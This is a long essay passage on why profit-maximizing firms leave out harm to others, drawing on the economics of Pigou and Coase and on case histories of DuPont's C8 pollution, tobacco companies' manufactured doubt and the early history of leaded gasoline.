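Governments try versions of both remedies on companies. A limit on emissions constrains something the profit target omits, and a tax changes the target itself. If the state charges the firm $40 for each unit, the firm will count the harm as a cost and make 60 units. This is Pigou's remedy, and it depends on someone knowing how much harm each unit does. If the state believes the harm is only $20 and sets the tax at that amount, the firm will make 80. The firm also has a reason to spend money on keeping the estimate low or preventing the tax from being enacted.

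Liability can have the same effect after the fact, by making the firm compensate the people it injures. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, began with a factory whose smoke harms its neighbors and observed that most economists, following Pigou, wanted to make the owner liable for the damage. He pointed out that the two sides could bargain instead. In the example, the last 40 units cost other people $1,600 and earn the firm $800, so the victims could offer the firm $1,200 to stop at 60 units, and both sides would gain. If bargaining cost nothing, they would settle on 60 units whether or not the law gave the firm a right to pollute, though the law would determine who paid whom.

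A factory and three neighbors might be able to bargain over harm, but the millions of people who breathed leaded exhaust could not. Each would have done better to let the others pay, and many didn't know there was anything to bargain about. People not yet born can't make an offer either.

Lawsuits also work poorly when victims are scattered, because a small loss isn't worth a lawyer's fee. Even victims who sue may struggle to prove what made them ill, since most diseases have more than one cause. If victims can prove their case only half the time, the firm expects to pay $20 a unit instead of $40 and makes 80 units.

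Limited liability is another reason a profit target can leave out harm. Shareholders in a limited company can lose only the money they put into it. Suppose the firm has paid out its earlier profits as dividends and holds only $1,000 when the claims arrive. It will pay $1,000 whether it has done $1,000 of harm or $4,000. Harm from any units after the first 25 therefore costs it nothing, and its most profitable output is again 100 units.

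Leo Strine (2025), in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, observes that shareholders often get back all their capital and more from companies that never fully compensate society for the damage their products do. Strine is a former chief justice of Delaware, the state whose law governs many of the largest American companies. His examples of harmful products include tobacco and leaded gasoline. He asks whether the shareholders of the big energy companies will ever have to return their gains because of climate change, and answers, "Of course not." He dismisses as "nonsense" the theory that shareholders are "residual claimants", who receive only what is left after the company has met every legitimate claim on it. If that theory were true, the company would pay for the harm before shareholders received any profit, and a firm that maximized their income would make 60 units.

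Strine says that large companies widen the gap by putting risky activities into subsidiaries, often offshore, that own too little to pay for the harm they cause. Competition makes restraint harder for everyone. He compares it to a badly refereed soccer match in which even the cleanest players are fouling to survive by the second half. But limited liability is a human invention, and he thinks lawmakers can withhold it. If a company's use of AI injures people, he would extend liability up the chain of owners to a company that can pay. If none can, he would make the individual investors pay.

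### DuPont and C8

In 2022 the Clark Center, a research center on markets, asked leading financial economists whether profit maximization creates significant negative externalities, and 47 percent said no while 30 percent said yes. The usual argument for "no" is that courts, regulators and the fear of a bad reputation back one another up, so that if one fails to prevent harm, another will. Shapira and Zingales chose to test this argument on DuPont because it was rich, two centuries old and widely admired, and so should have been among the companies least likely to pollute on a grand scale.

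DuPont used perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA), which it called C8, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia from 1951. C8 doesn't break down in the environment, and it builds up in human blood. By the early 1980s DuPont's scientists knew that it was toxic to animals. A study by 3M, which supplied the chemical, found eye and nostril defects in the fetuses of exposed rats. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven women who had worked with C8, and two had the same kind of defects. In 1984 employees quietly collected tap water from nearby towns and found C8 in it.

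That May, the nine heads of DuPont's business units met to decide whether to give up C8 and, if they kept it, whether to pay to reduce the emissions. They understood that the medical and legal departments favored giving it up. They kept it without paying to reduce the emissions, and more than doubled production.

Litigation later made public the memo of that meeting and thousands of other documents. Shapira and Zingales used them to work out what each choice was worth in 1984.

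| Item | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Profit from continuing to use C8 | About $1.1 billion |
| Cost of building and running an incinerator to reduce emissions | $18.8 million |
| Harm to the health of people nearby | At least $369 million |
| Fines and settlements that DuPont paid up to 2017 | About $100 million |

The estimate of harm is deliberately low. It covers only the 70,000 people in the six nearest water districts and only the six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer, that an independent panel of scientists linked to C8 in 2012. It leaves out damage to the environment and years of living with an illness. On these figures, the incinerator would have been worth building even if it had prevented just over 5% of the harm.

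DuPont, however, had to compare the cost of the incinerator with what it expected to pay, not with the harm. The fines and settlements came to more than $1.1 billion before adjusting for inflation, but they arrived very late. The largest, $670 million to settle some 3,500 personal injury suits, came in 2017, 33 years after the meeting. Shapira and Zingales discount the payments at 9.8 percent a year, the return on safe government debt in 1984. A dollar invested at that rate in 1984 would have grown to almost $22 by 2017, so the $670 million was worth only about $31 million at the time of the decision.

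If DuPont was certain to pay, spending $18.8 million on the incinerator would have avoided payments worth $100 million in 1984. If the chance of being held liable was below about 19 percent, the incinerator cost more than it could be expected to save, and shareholders who wanted only money did better without it. The break-even chance was that high largely because the payments came so late. If every payment had come ten years sooner, the total would have been worth $255 million in 1984, and the break-even chance would have been 7.4 percent. Payments after 2017 change little, since a billion dollars paid in 2025 adds about $22 million to the 1984 value.

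Shapira and Zingales cannot determine what probability the executives had in mind, but they argue it was very likely under 19 percent. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered chemical companies reduced penalties if they reported risks they had withheld. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined, which suggests that companies had usually been able to withhold risks without being penalized.

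They also point to the luck that brought DuPont to court. A farming family whose cattle had died found the lawyer Robert Bilott through a family connection. He normally defended chemical companies and knew how to read their files. DuPont's managers had written candid emails without realizing that the company's servers kept them. West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they could prove an injury. And Bilott's team used settlement money for a health study that paid residents $400 each to give blood and answer questions, and the study produced the evidence of disease. If each of these four events had an independent, even chance of happening, the chance of all four was about 6 percent. This argument is weaker than the one from the EPA's figures, because it covers only one route to liability, and DuPont might have ended up in court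 by another.

The other safeguards did little in the meantime. The federal law of 1976 on toxic substances let chemicals already in use stay in use, and relied on companies to report any "substantial risk" themselves. DuPont had set its own community safety guideline for C8 at 1 part per billion. After finding more than that near the plant, it eventually adopted a guideline of 150. Reputation was a weak safeguard because the press first took a serious interest in 2003, when 19 of the 29 people on the board in 1984 had already died or retired. Shapira and Zingales conclude that reputation deters harms that are immediate, concentrated and certain. They conclude that it fails when harms are delayed, dispersed and a matter of probability, and the harm from carbon dioxide is of this kind.

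The study covers a single company, so it shows that pollution can be profitable and how, but not how often. It also leaves some doubt about whether DuPont was indifferent in the strict sense. If the executives had known the true harm and counted each dollar of it as a loss of even six cents, they would have built the incinerator. But the memo of the 1984 meeting records a consensus that C8 was not a health hazard at low levels of long-term exposure, and Shapira and Zingales found no clear evidence that senior people consciously decided to hurt anyone. They did find a reluctance to learn more. In 1991 the company's scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

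DuPont's treatment of its own staff makes ignorance a less convincing explanation. After the 3M study, it moved women out of the C8 unit and set very low limits for employees' exposure. The executives at the 1984 meeting heard that workers' exposure was within those limits, but the memo contains no such assurance about the people drinking the water. One would expect this difference from a company that counts an injury only when it is likely to be held responsible for it, although managers may also have cared more about people they worked with than about strangers downstream.

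## Tobacco companies and the harm to their own customers

Before 1900, few doctors saw a case of lung cancer. Factories began rolling cigarettes by machine in the 1880s, and by 1920 cigarette smoking was common in much of Europe and North America. According to *This is not a pipe*, lung cancer rose about 25 years after smoking did. Because of this delay, it was hard to see at first that smoking was the cause, and people could easily dispute it later.

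### From the first evidence to the Frank Statement

In 1912 Isaac Adler noticed that lung tumors were becoming more common as cigarettes did. *Maintaining momentum*, a history of lung cancer in the United States, traces the first formal suggestion of a link to him. In 1939 the surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey published a paper connecting smoking with lung cancer. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared lung cancer patients with other people and found a strong association between smoking and the disease.

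Smokers might have differed from nonsmokers in some other way, so researchers also followed healthy people from both groups over time, allowing for age, sex and occupation. *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States* reports that smoking 35 cigarettes a day multiplied the chance of dying from lung cancer by 40. Tar from cigarette smoke also caused cancer on the shaved skin of mice and rabbits. Scientists came to consider the link proven in 1954, according to the same review.

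By 1953, the public had begun to hear about the harm from smoking. That December, the presidents of five companies (Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson, Lorillard and American Tobacco) met to plan a joint response, and they hired the publicist John Hill's firm to help. *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), a D.C. Circuit ruling in a fraud case that the US government brought decades later, describes their plans in detail. The companies agreed that none of them would seek an advantage by suggesting that its cigarettes were less risky than others, such as by claiming that a filter or a special choice of tobacco made a brand less likely to cause "you-know-what".

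A firm that injures its customers normally has to fear that a rival with a safer product will win them over by telling them about the danger. The agreement would have removed that fear. Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005) calls the agreement "alleged". The companies can't have kept to it strictly, since they later sold low-tar brands as less harmful.

Hill persuaded the executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it (Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues, 2024, *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*). In 1954 they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research, whose senior staff included Robert Hockett, a scientist from the sugar industry's research foundation. The committee funded scientists, and the plan was to amplify those who doubted that smoking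 caused disease.

On January 4, 1954, the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. They presented the link with lung cancer as unproven, denied that cigarettes were injurious and called for more research. They also promised to treat people's health as "paramount to every other consideration in our business". Taken literally, this promise is the opposite of indifference, because it would require a company to give up any amount of profit to prevent an illness.

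The companies' lawyers later argued that the pledges in the Frank Statement were not false when made. This is at least arguable for January 1954, because scientists were only then reaching agreement, and Fisher was still objecting years later. But the companies kept calling the matter an "open question" for more than forty years.

### What the companies knew, said and did

People inside the companies accepted much earlier that smoking causes disease. William Farone, a scientist whom Philip Morris hired in 1976 to help develop a less hazardous cigarette, testified that he never talked with a scientist there who denied it. The executives he dealt with discussed how to respond to the evidence but did not challenge its validity. Reynolds issued a press release and a newspaper advertisement calling the connection between smoking and disease "an open controversy" 28 years after its own scientists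 had described the presence of carcinogens in cigarettes as well established.

In 1969 Helmut Wakeham, the head of research at Philip Morris, gave the company's president, Joseph Cullman, information about the danger of smoking during pregnancy. In a 1971 television interview, Cullman falsely denied that cigarettes posed a hazard to pregnant women or their infants. In 1977 a company lawyer warned him that an industry-sponsored project had concluded that cigarette smoke causes emphysema.

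By then the evidence from outside the industry was overwhelming. The US Surgeon General's 1964 report drew on seven studies that had followed smokers and nonsmokers. Across the seven, smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of nonsmokers. American Tobacco had run two studies that found no excess deaths among smokers, but the report's committee dismissed both. As *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* explains, the company had compared its workers with the general population, which includes people too ill to hold a job, and had not recorded which workers smoked.

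In a 1969 memo on how to compete with the facts the public had already absorbed, an executive at Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product". This strategy, called manufactured doubt, is a paid effort to make well-supported findings look unsettled. A smoker who thought the experts were still arguing had a reason to put off quitting, perhaps for years, so the companies didn't have to convince anyone that cigarettes were safe. William Kloepfer, the publicity chief of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, warned the institute's president that a court might one day find that "we are making false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes".

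Tobacco companies needed research to sustain doubt about the harms of smoking. The Council for Tobacco Research paid for "special projects" designed to produce favorable results and witnesses for use in lawsuits. To study secondhand smoke, which harms bystanders, the companies founded the Center for Indoor Air Research, which made their studies look independent. They thought public opinion about secondhand smoke might decide whether the industry survived, and they worried that their own research would produce unfavorable results.

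The companies also studied nicotine closely, including how a cigarette's design affects the dose, and designed cigarettes to create and sustain addiction. Reynolds researchers wrote in 1991, "We are basically in the nicotine business." In public, a Tobacco Institute vice-president compared the smoker's attachment to cigarettes to that of a "news junkie" or a "chocoholic", and a president of Philip Morris testified that cigarettes were no more addictive than Gummi Bears.

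Low-tar or "light" cigarettes depended on this knowledge of nicotine. Smokers who switch to a weaker brand still crave the same dose of nicotine, so they take more puffs, inhale more deeply, cover the ventilation holes with their fingers or smoke more cigarettes. They take in about as much tar as before. The companies understood this by the late 1960s and early 1970s, in some respects better than public health officials did. A 1978 British American Tobacco memo described how most habitual smokers compensate in this way. The companies nevertheless offered light brands as "health reassurance" to people thinking about quitting.

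Smokers who switched to a light brand because of that reassurance, instead of quitting, could die as a result. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* (Jha, 2020) reports that smokers who quit before the age of 40 avoid nearly all the added risk of death, while those who start young and never quit lose at least ten years of life on average. A 35-year-old who switched instead of quitting gave up most of that protection.

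Jha also found that the largest risks fall on people who start smoking early in adult life, and these were the customers the companies most needed. The trial judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the companies had marketed to young people, despite their denials, to secure "replacement smokers" for those who died, fell ill or quit. The companies also ran programs, typically with governments, that were supposed to discourage young people from smoking. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri, 2025), the companies' internal papers show that the programs' real purpose was to fight regulation, and the programs either had no effect or increased smoking.

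### The documents and the 1998 settlement

Outsiders learned most of this in the 1990s, after whistle-blowers leaked internal documents and courts made the companies hand over many more. The first research based on the documents appeared in 1995. By then, American states were suing the companies to recover the cost of treating smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes.

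In November 1998 the companies settled with 46 states for more than $200 billion. The other four had already settled. The companies would pay over many years, so the money was worth less than half that amount at the time. The payments rise and fall with the number of cigarettes sold, so they work much like a cigarette tax, and the companies raised prices to cover them. The settlement restricted advertising aimed at the young and closed the Tobacco Institute and the Council for Tobacco Research.

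Individual smokers had much less success. The US Department of Health and Human Services says tobacco companies deliberately made lawsuits so expensive that only a tiny fraction of the people harmed by tobacco ever sued on their own. One who did, named Carter, won $750,000 from a jury in 1996, but the company he sued appealed for as long as it could and didn't pay him until 2001.

### United States v. Philip Morris

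The federal government sued nine manufacturers and two trade organizations in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO). Congress wrote the law to fight organized crime, but it also allows civil suits. The government had to show that the companies had worked together as an "enterprise" and committed a pattern of racketeering acts, in this case using the mail or broadcasts to further a fraud. Judge Kessler heard the case without a jury. The trial began in September 2004 and lasted nine months. It included 84 witnesses in court, written testimony from 162 witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits.

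Before the trial, Kessler found that eleven senior people at Philip Morris had broken her order to preserve documents. She barred them from testifying and fined the company $250,000 for each of them, $2.75 million in all, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies Home*.

In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the tobacco companies had schemed to defraud smokers and potential smokers. She found that they had falsely denied that smoking causes disease and is addictive, that secondhand smoke is harmful, that they controlled nicotine to keep people addicted, and that they marketed to the young. They had also misrepresented light cigarettes and suppressed research and documents. She listed 108 racketeering acts, and the companies' own admissions were enough to establish 79 of them.

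In a passage reprinted in Mooney's *Seven Days to Go*, Kessler wrote that the companies had sold a lethal product with "a single-minded focus on their financial success" and had disregarded the suffering and social costs it caused. Such disregard is close to indifference. She also condemned the industry's lawyers, who had told scientists what to study, checked their papers before publication and planned the destruction of documents.

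The government failed to prove that the companies had deliberately held back feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes, a claim that bears on motive.

On appeal, the companies objected that Kessler had inferred intent by combining what different employees knew. The appeals judges also doubted this approach, because it could hold a company liable for a fraud that no one in it intended. They upheld the ruling on the narrower ground that particular senior executives had made or approved statements knowing they were false or recklessly disregarding whether they were true. The case differs from Rio Tinto's at Juukan Gorge, where the survey may never have influenced the decision as it should have. The cigarette companies used their research to guide strategy, product design and advertising, and executives received some of the worst results directly.

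The appeals court removed the two trade organizations from the case and upheld most of the rest in 2009. It did not rule on the findings about youth marketing because they made no difference to the outcome, so only Kessler's ruling supports them. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

The ruling cost the companies little. The government had wanted them to give up $280 billion of past profits, but the appeals court decided during the trial that the civil part of RICO doesn't allow this. Kessler could only issue orders to prevent future fraud, such as a ban on words like "light" and "mild". The *Los Angeles Times* article *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* called the result a largely moral victory, and Mooney noted that tobacco shares rose.

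Kessler also ordered the companies to publish corrections, and they fought over the wording for years. In 2015 the appeals court ruled that she could not make them announce that they had deliberately deceived the public, according to Justia's summary of *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2015). It also ruled that they were too late to object to admitting that they had designed cigarettes to ensure addiction. The corrections ran in newspapers and on television in 2017 and 2018. According to Stops With Me, signs went up in nearly 200,000 shops from mid-2023 to mid-2025, around seventy years after the Frank Statement.

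### Canada's settlement and the companies' recent conduct

The largest recent settlement is Canadian. In 2015 a Quebec court awarded smokers more than C$15 billion in two class actions against Imperial Tobacco Canada, JTI-Macdonald, and Rothmans, Benson & Hedges. The companies lost their appeal in March 2019 and then obtained protection from their creditors, which delayed payment. In March 2025 an Ontario court approved a C$32.5 billion settlement of all the claims against them. Around C$24 billion goes to the provinces and territories and more than C$4 billion to the Quebec smokers and their heirs. After a large first payment, the companies pay the rest out of their profits over many years, so the provinces now have a financial interest in continued cigarette sales.

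The companies no longer deny that smoking causes disease, but Gilmore and colleagues think that much of the companies' conduct has returned to the old pattern. They say that companies recruit medical professionals, publish poor research on e-cigarettes and other new nicotine products, and use these products to argue for a place in policymaking. Braun and colleagues counted 166 scientific articles with tobacco industry funding in 2009 and 413 in 2021. The increase alone is weak evidence of manipulation, because most of the work was in fields such as chemistry and the largest funder by far was China's state-owned tobacco company.

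### Whether the companies were indifferent

Tobacco executives made false statements in order to keep people smoking and avoid lawsuits, so in the terms of the *Model Penal Code* they deceived the public purposely. The deaths were not their purpose, since the companies lost customers when smokers died.

Philip Morris paid Farone to work on a less hazardous cigarette, and if he had found one that cost no more and sold as well, the company would have had every reason to switch. A malicious company would give up money to have more of its customers die. Even so, the companies had decades of research showing that many of their customers would die from smoking, though not which ones. On that evidence, they caused the deaths knowingly, and ignorance is not a plausible explanation after the 1960s.

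Indifference is harder to tell from weak concern, since a company with either could go on selling cigarettes if the profit was large enough. The less profit the companies made for each death, the weaker their concern must have been.

### Proctor's sum

Nautilus' *To a Cigarette Maker, Your Life Is Worth About $10,000* quotes a 2013 paper in which Robert Proctor, a historian at Stanford, calculated the value of a human life to a cigarette manufacturer. A manufacturer makes about one cent of profit on a cigarette, and about one person dies for every million cigarettes smoked, so it makes about $10,000 for each death. Proctor concluded that a human life is worth about $10,000 to the manufacturer, because it will not give up that profit to prevent the death.

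Jha supports the death rate, giving about one death per million cigarettes in the United States and Canada and about 1.3 in the UK. Proctor put peak global sales at about 6 trillion cigarettes a year. At one death per million, that would mean 6 million deaths a year, close to Jha's annual worldwide toll of five to six million. The comparison is only approximate because people who die this year mostly smoked their cigarettes decades ago.

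Governments use a much higher figure when they decide how much to spend on safety. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that amount the value of a statistical life. In 2010 the EPA used $9.1 million when it proposed limits on air pollution, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used $7.9 million when it proposed new cigarette warnings. At the FDA's value, each cigarette does $7.90 of harm, or $158 for a pack of twenty.

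Proctor's figure is sensitive to both of its inputs. It also rests on the assumption that if one company stopped selling cigarettes, its customers would stop smoking. Many would buy another brand instead. If nine in ten did so, the company would give up ten times as much profit for each death it prevented.

| Assumption | Profit given up per death prevented |
|---|---|
| One cent a cigarette, one death per million | $10,000 |
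| One cent a cigarette, 1.3 deaths per million | About $7,700 |
| Ten cents a cigarette, one death per million | $100,000 |
| Ten cents a cigarette, one death per million, nine in ten customers switch brands | $1 million |

Even the last figure, a hundred times Proctor's, is only about an eighth of the FDA's value for a life. So a company that valued its customers' lives at anything near the FDA's figure would have stopped selling cigarettes, unless it thought that the smokers' own choice justified the sales.

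The calculation gives only an upper limit on the value a company places on a life, and it does not prove that any executive ever set such a value. A company that keeps selling when it earns $10,000 per death may value a life at $9,000 or at nothing. The limit is higher if managers discount the future, because the profit comes now and the death decades later. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a manager who counted a death today at $40,000 would count one thirty years away at a little over $9,000, and would keep selling.

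This calculation also shows why lawsuits did little to deter the companies. Leaving aside legal costs, a company that makes $10,000 per death still profits if fewer than one death in 75 leads to an award the size of Carter's.

Jha conservatively estimates that smoking killed about 41 million people in the United States, the UK and Canada between 1960 and 2020. Worldwide, it killed about 100 million people in the twentieth century and has already killed about as many in this one. If people go on smoking as they do now, the total for this century may reach a billion.

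### The companies' defense

None of these figures includes the pleasure many smokers got from smoking. From 1966 every pack sold in the United States carried a warning that cigarettes might be hazardous to health, and tens of millions of people kept buying cigarettes. A company that sells climbing equipment also profits from customers who may die, and few people would call it indifferent for respecting their choice. If smokers knew the risk and thought the pleasure was worth it, valuing their deaths at an official rate overrides their judgment about their own lives.

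This defense works only if the choice to smoke is reasonably free, and addiction makes it less free. Most people who take up smoking are young, and those who want to quit twenty years later have to overcome a dependence that the manufacturer designed the cigarette to maintain. Japan Tobacco International told New Zealand's government that a "dramatic reduction" in nicotine would amount to prohibition. That argument is awkward for a company that appeals to free choice, because it implies that few people would choose cigarettes without the addictive drug. Addiction makes quitting much harder than deciding not to buy something. *Looking back and planning ahead*, an account of New Zealand's policy, goes further and replies that "addiction removes choice", which is too strong, because millions of smokers have quit.

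The defense also depends on smokers having known the risk. The 1966 warning was only that smoking "may be" hazardous, and the companies spent the following decades disputing even that. Jha reports that most American adults surveyed are still surprisingly unaware of how large the risks are. People did respond to what they learned. American cigarette sales peaked in 1963, and the share of adults who smoked began a steady decline at about the time of the Surgeon General's report. If the companies had believed that fully informed customers would smoke just as much, they would have had little reason to pay to create doubt about the risks, except to protect themselves in court.

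At the trial, the companies argued that their statements had not been material, meaning important, to anyone's decision to buy cigarettes. The appeals court held that a statement is material if it would matter to a reasonable person, whether or not anyone bought cigarettes because of it. That was enough to establish fraud, but the trial did not determine how many smokers would have quit if the companies had told them the truth. Some of the 41 million would have smoked anyway.

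## Leaded gasoline and the harm to workers and bystanders

Workers who made tetraethyl lead could become delirious and die within days, and newspapers reported their deaths on the front page. Children who breathed exhaust from leaded gasoline or swallowed the lead dust lost a few IQ points each, but nobody had convincing evidence of such losses at ordinary exposures until 1979. The companies made the factories safer but disputed the harm to the public for about fifty years.

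### Why General Motors chose lead

A gasoline engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air and then ignites it. *Thomas Midgley and the toxic legacy of leaded fuel* explains that the engine works best when the mixture explodes at one point in the cycle. If the mixture ignites too early, the engine makes a metallic noise called knocking, loses power and may be damaged. Higher compression gets more work out of the same fuel but also causes more knocking, so the poor gasoline of the time limited how efficient engines could be.

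Charles Kettering had a personal interest in stopping engine knock. The 1912 Cadillac used his electric starter and ignition, and when it knocked badly, critics blamed his equipment. Kettering rightly suspected the fuel. His assistant Thomas Midgley spent years testing additives, and General Motors (GM) bought the laboratory in 1919. On December 9, 1921, Midgley found that tetraethyl lead stopped the knock at about one part in a thousand. Kovarik (2005) reports in *ETHYL* that a gallon needed only 2 to 4 grams, which cost about a penny.

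Two months earlier, Midgley had driven to an engineers' meeting in a car running on gasoline mixed with 30 percent ethanol, and had praised its "tremendous advantages and minor disadvantages". Kitman (2000), in *The Secret History of Lead*, a magazine investigation very hostile to the industry, writes that GM lost interest in ethanol because the company couldn't patent it, anyone with a still could make it, and the oil companies hated it as a rival fuel. With a patent on leaded gasoline, GM could earn money on almost every gallon sold. Kettering also badly needed a success, because GM gave up on his air-cooled engine in 1923 after four expensive years.

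In March 1923 Midgley wrote to Kettering that they could count on at least 20 percent of the gasoline sold in the country, at three cents gross a gallon. Kovarik calculated the total in dollars. One can calculate the quantity of lead from the same figures, if each gallon contained 3 grams of additive.

| Item | Yearly amount |
|---|---|
| Gasoline sold in the United States | About 6 billion gallons |
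| One-fifth of the market | 1.2 billion gallons |
| Gross income at 3 cents a gallon | $36 million |
| Profit, with costs below 1 cent a gallon | More than $24 million |
| Additive at 3 grams a gallon | 3,600 tonnes |
| Lead in the additive, about 64 percent of its weight | About 2,300 tonnes |

Most of this lead would end up in the air. Lead alone left deposits that fouled the engine, so Midgley added bromine and chlorine compounds that carried the lead out through the tailpipe (Jones, 2021, *Can we ever get the lead out?*). The sales estimate was also far too low. By 1973, American gasoline contained about 200,000 tons of lead a year, roughly eighty times the amount in the table.

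### The warnings and the deaths of workers

William Mansfield Clark, a laboratory director at the US Public Health Service, called leaded gasoline a "serious menace to public health" in October 1922, four months before it went on sale. He expected each gallon to give off about 4 grams of lead oxide, which would build up along busy roads and in tunnels. A senior colleague asked for an investigation, but the head of the pharmacology division said trials would take too long and suggested relying on the industry's data. The chemist Charles Kraus, who had worked on tetraethyl lead for years, told Midgley that it had killed a member of his dissertation committee. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and an expert on poison gas, turned down GM's offer to study the additive because he wanted more freedom than the company would give him.

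The Surgeon General then asked about the danger from exhaust. Midgley replied that the companies had considered the question seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". He still predicted that lead would be undetectable on the average street. He was suffering from lead poisoning himself and soon left for Miami to recover. A filling station in Dayton, Ohio, sold the first leaded gasoline in February 1923.

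Factory workers faced much higher doses. DuPont, which owned part of GM, opened a plant for the additive at Deepwater, New Jersey, in August 1923, and a worker there died of poisoning within a month. Two more men died at GM's Dayton works in April 1924. That August, GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey, now Exxon, formed the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive, and Standard started production at its Bayway refinery. DuPont engineers visited the refinery in September and found the safety precautions "grossly inadequate", but Standard dismissed their suggestions.

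In late October, five Bayway workers died within days of each other. Some victims saw imaginary insects or became so violent that they needed straitjackets. More than 80 percent of the staff died or suffered severe poisoning. Reporters learned that the workers called the product "loony gas". Counts of the dead vary. Kovarik gives both five and seven for Bayway. His total for the three sites is about 19 in his 2005 history and 17 in a later article for The Conversation.

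On October 30, 1924, Midgley faced the press at Standard's headquarters in New York. He poured tetraethyl lead over his hands, held a bottle of it under his nose for about a minute, and said that doing this every day would pose no risk to him. He blamed the deaths on workers who hadn't followed instructions. The demonstration showed, at most, that one brief exposure doesn't make a man collapse immediately. Critics were worried about small doses over many years, because lead accumulates in the body. Midgley probably wouldn't have risked his own health if he had thought he was lying, so the demonstration is some evidence that he believed what he said, but he had no good evidence that he was right.

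### The government study and the 1925 conference

GM hired the US Bureau of Mines in September 1923 to test the exhaust from leaded gasoline on animals. The contract barred the bureau from issuing its usual progress reports, because GM feared "scare headlines" before the facts were known. In June 1924 GM added a right to comment on manuscripts before publication, and after August the Ethyl Corporation demanded a right to approve them as well. Bureau staff avoided the word "lead" in their letters to each other, in case one reached the newspapers.

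The bureau published its findings the day after Midgley's demonstration and called the danger of lead building up in the streets "seemingly remote". Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician known for studying lead poisoning in factories, pointed out that the bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust collect. Henderson objected that the bureau had looked for acute poisoning and ignored chronic poisoning.

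The contract is better evidence about GM's motives than the results are. GM might have paid for a study to reassure buyers and officials even if it gave the public's health no weight. If it had wanted only to know whether its product was safe, it might have asked for silence until the work was done, but it would have had no use for a veto over the findings.

New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey had banned leaded gasoline by then. On Christmas Eve, men from GM, Standard and DuPont privately asked the Surgeon General to hold a public hearing. Ethyl suspended sales shortly before the hearing, which took place in May 1925. Frank Howard of Standard called the additive a "gift of God" and said the companies could not give it up over a remote probability of harm. Henderson had already predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline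 before the public and the government noticed.

The meeting lasted one day and left the question to a committee of medical experts. The committee examined 252 Ohio drivers and garage workers and found more stored lead in those exposed to leaded gasoline, but no clear cases of poisoning. To judge the general public's exposure, it relied on an Ethyl test in which about 70 percent of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. That result is hard to reconcile with Midgley's efforts to stop lead from building up in engines.

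In January 1926 the committee found "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that wider use and longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and it urged Congress to pay for further studies. One member, David Edsall of Harvard, called the report "half-baked". *The New York Times* reported that there was no danger, and Congress never funded the studies. By 1936 about 90 percent of American gasoline contained the additive.

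### Whether there was an alternative

Hamilton told Kettering at the conference that there were thousands of better things to put in gasoline, and he offered her twice her salary if she would name one. Midgley had said a month earlier that tetraethyl lead was the only material known to science that would work.

Both men knew otherwise. Kovarik found that they had studied ethanol since the early years of their research. Midgley had applied for a patent on an alcohol blend in 1920, and in a 1922 internal memo he called alcohol "the fuel of the future". A week before the conference, the US Department of Commerce reported that about two dozen other industrial countries routinely used alcohol in motor fuel. Standard itself sold a blend of gasoline and benzol, which contains benzene. That September, Howard wrote to Kettering that such blends matched or beat Ethyl gasoline at preventing knock.

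There was nevertheless an economic case for lead. Jones, who is more sympathetic to Midgley than Kovarik or Kitman, stresses that most other additives worked only in high concentrations. Ethanol had to make up 10 to 20 percent of the fuel, so GM would have needed 120 to 240 million gallons a year to treat the 1.2 billion gallons in Midgley's estimate. About one million gallons of the lead additive would have been enough, since a liter treated 300 gallons. In 1925 a Ford employee told a member of the committee about a promising German source of synthetic alcohol, but it produced only 60,000 gallons a month, less than 1 percent of even the lower ethanol requirement. Distillers could have expanded, and each gallon of ethanol would have replaced a gallon of gasoline, though ethanol contained less energy. But the oil companies would have had to buy a large share of their product from farmers and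 distillers, and GM would have earned nothing from it.

Jones also credits lead with doubling an engine's power or halving the fuel it needed. This gain came from higher compression, which ethanol also made possible. Carmakers mostly used the extra power to sell faster cars, and Kitman reports that the average fuel economy of American cars fell from 1925 until the 1970s.

The claim that no alternative existed was therefore false, and the men who made it knew that. They could have defended a narrower claim, that no alternative was as cheap and easy to distribute. Kettering came close to saying this when he conceded that alcohol and other fuels prevented knock but said the industry couldn't get that result in its great volume of ordinary gasoline. A regulator who heard the narrower claim could have asked how much more the alternatives would cost and whether avoiding lead was worth the price,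 but the false claim prevented that comparison.

### Kehoe's rule

Robert Kehoe, a young doctor at the University of Cincinnati whom Kettering had hired in 1924, gave the industry its lasting argument. He told the conference that the companies would stop selling leaded gasoline if someone showed it was dangerous, but that nobody should give up such a valuable product on the basis of opinions. Under this principle, now called the Kehoe rule, a product stays on sale until someone proves it harmful. A precautionary rule would require proof of safety before sale.

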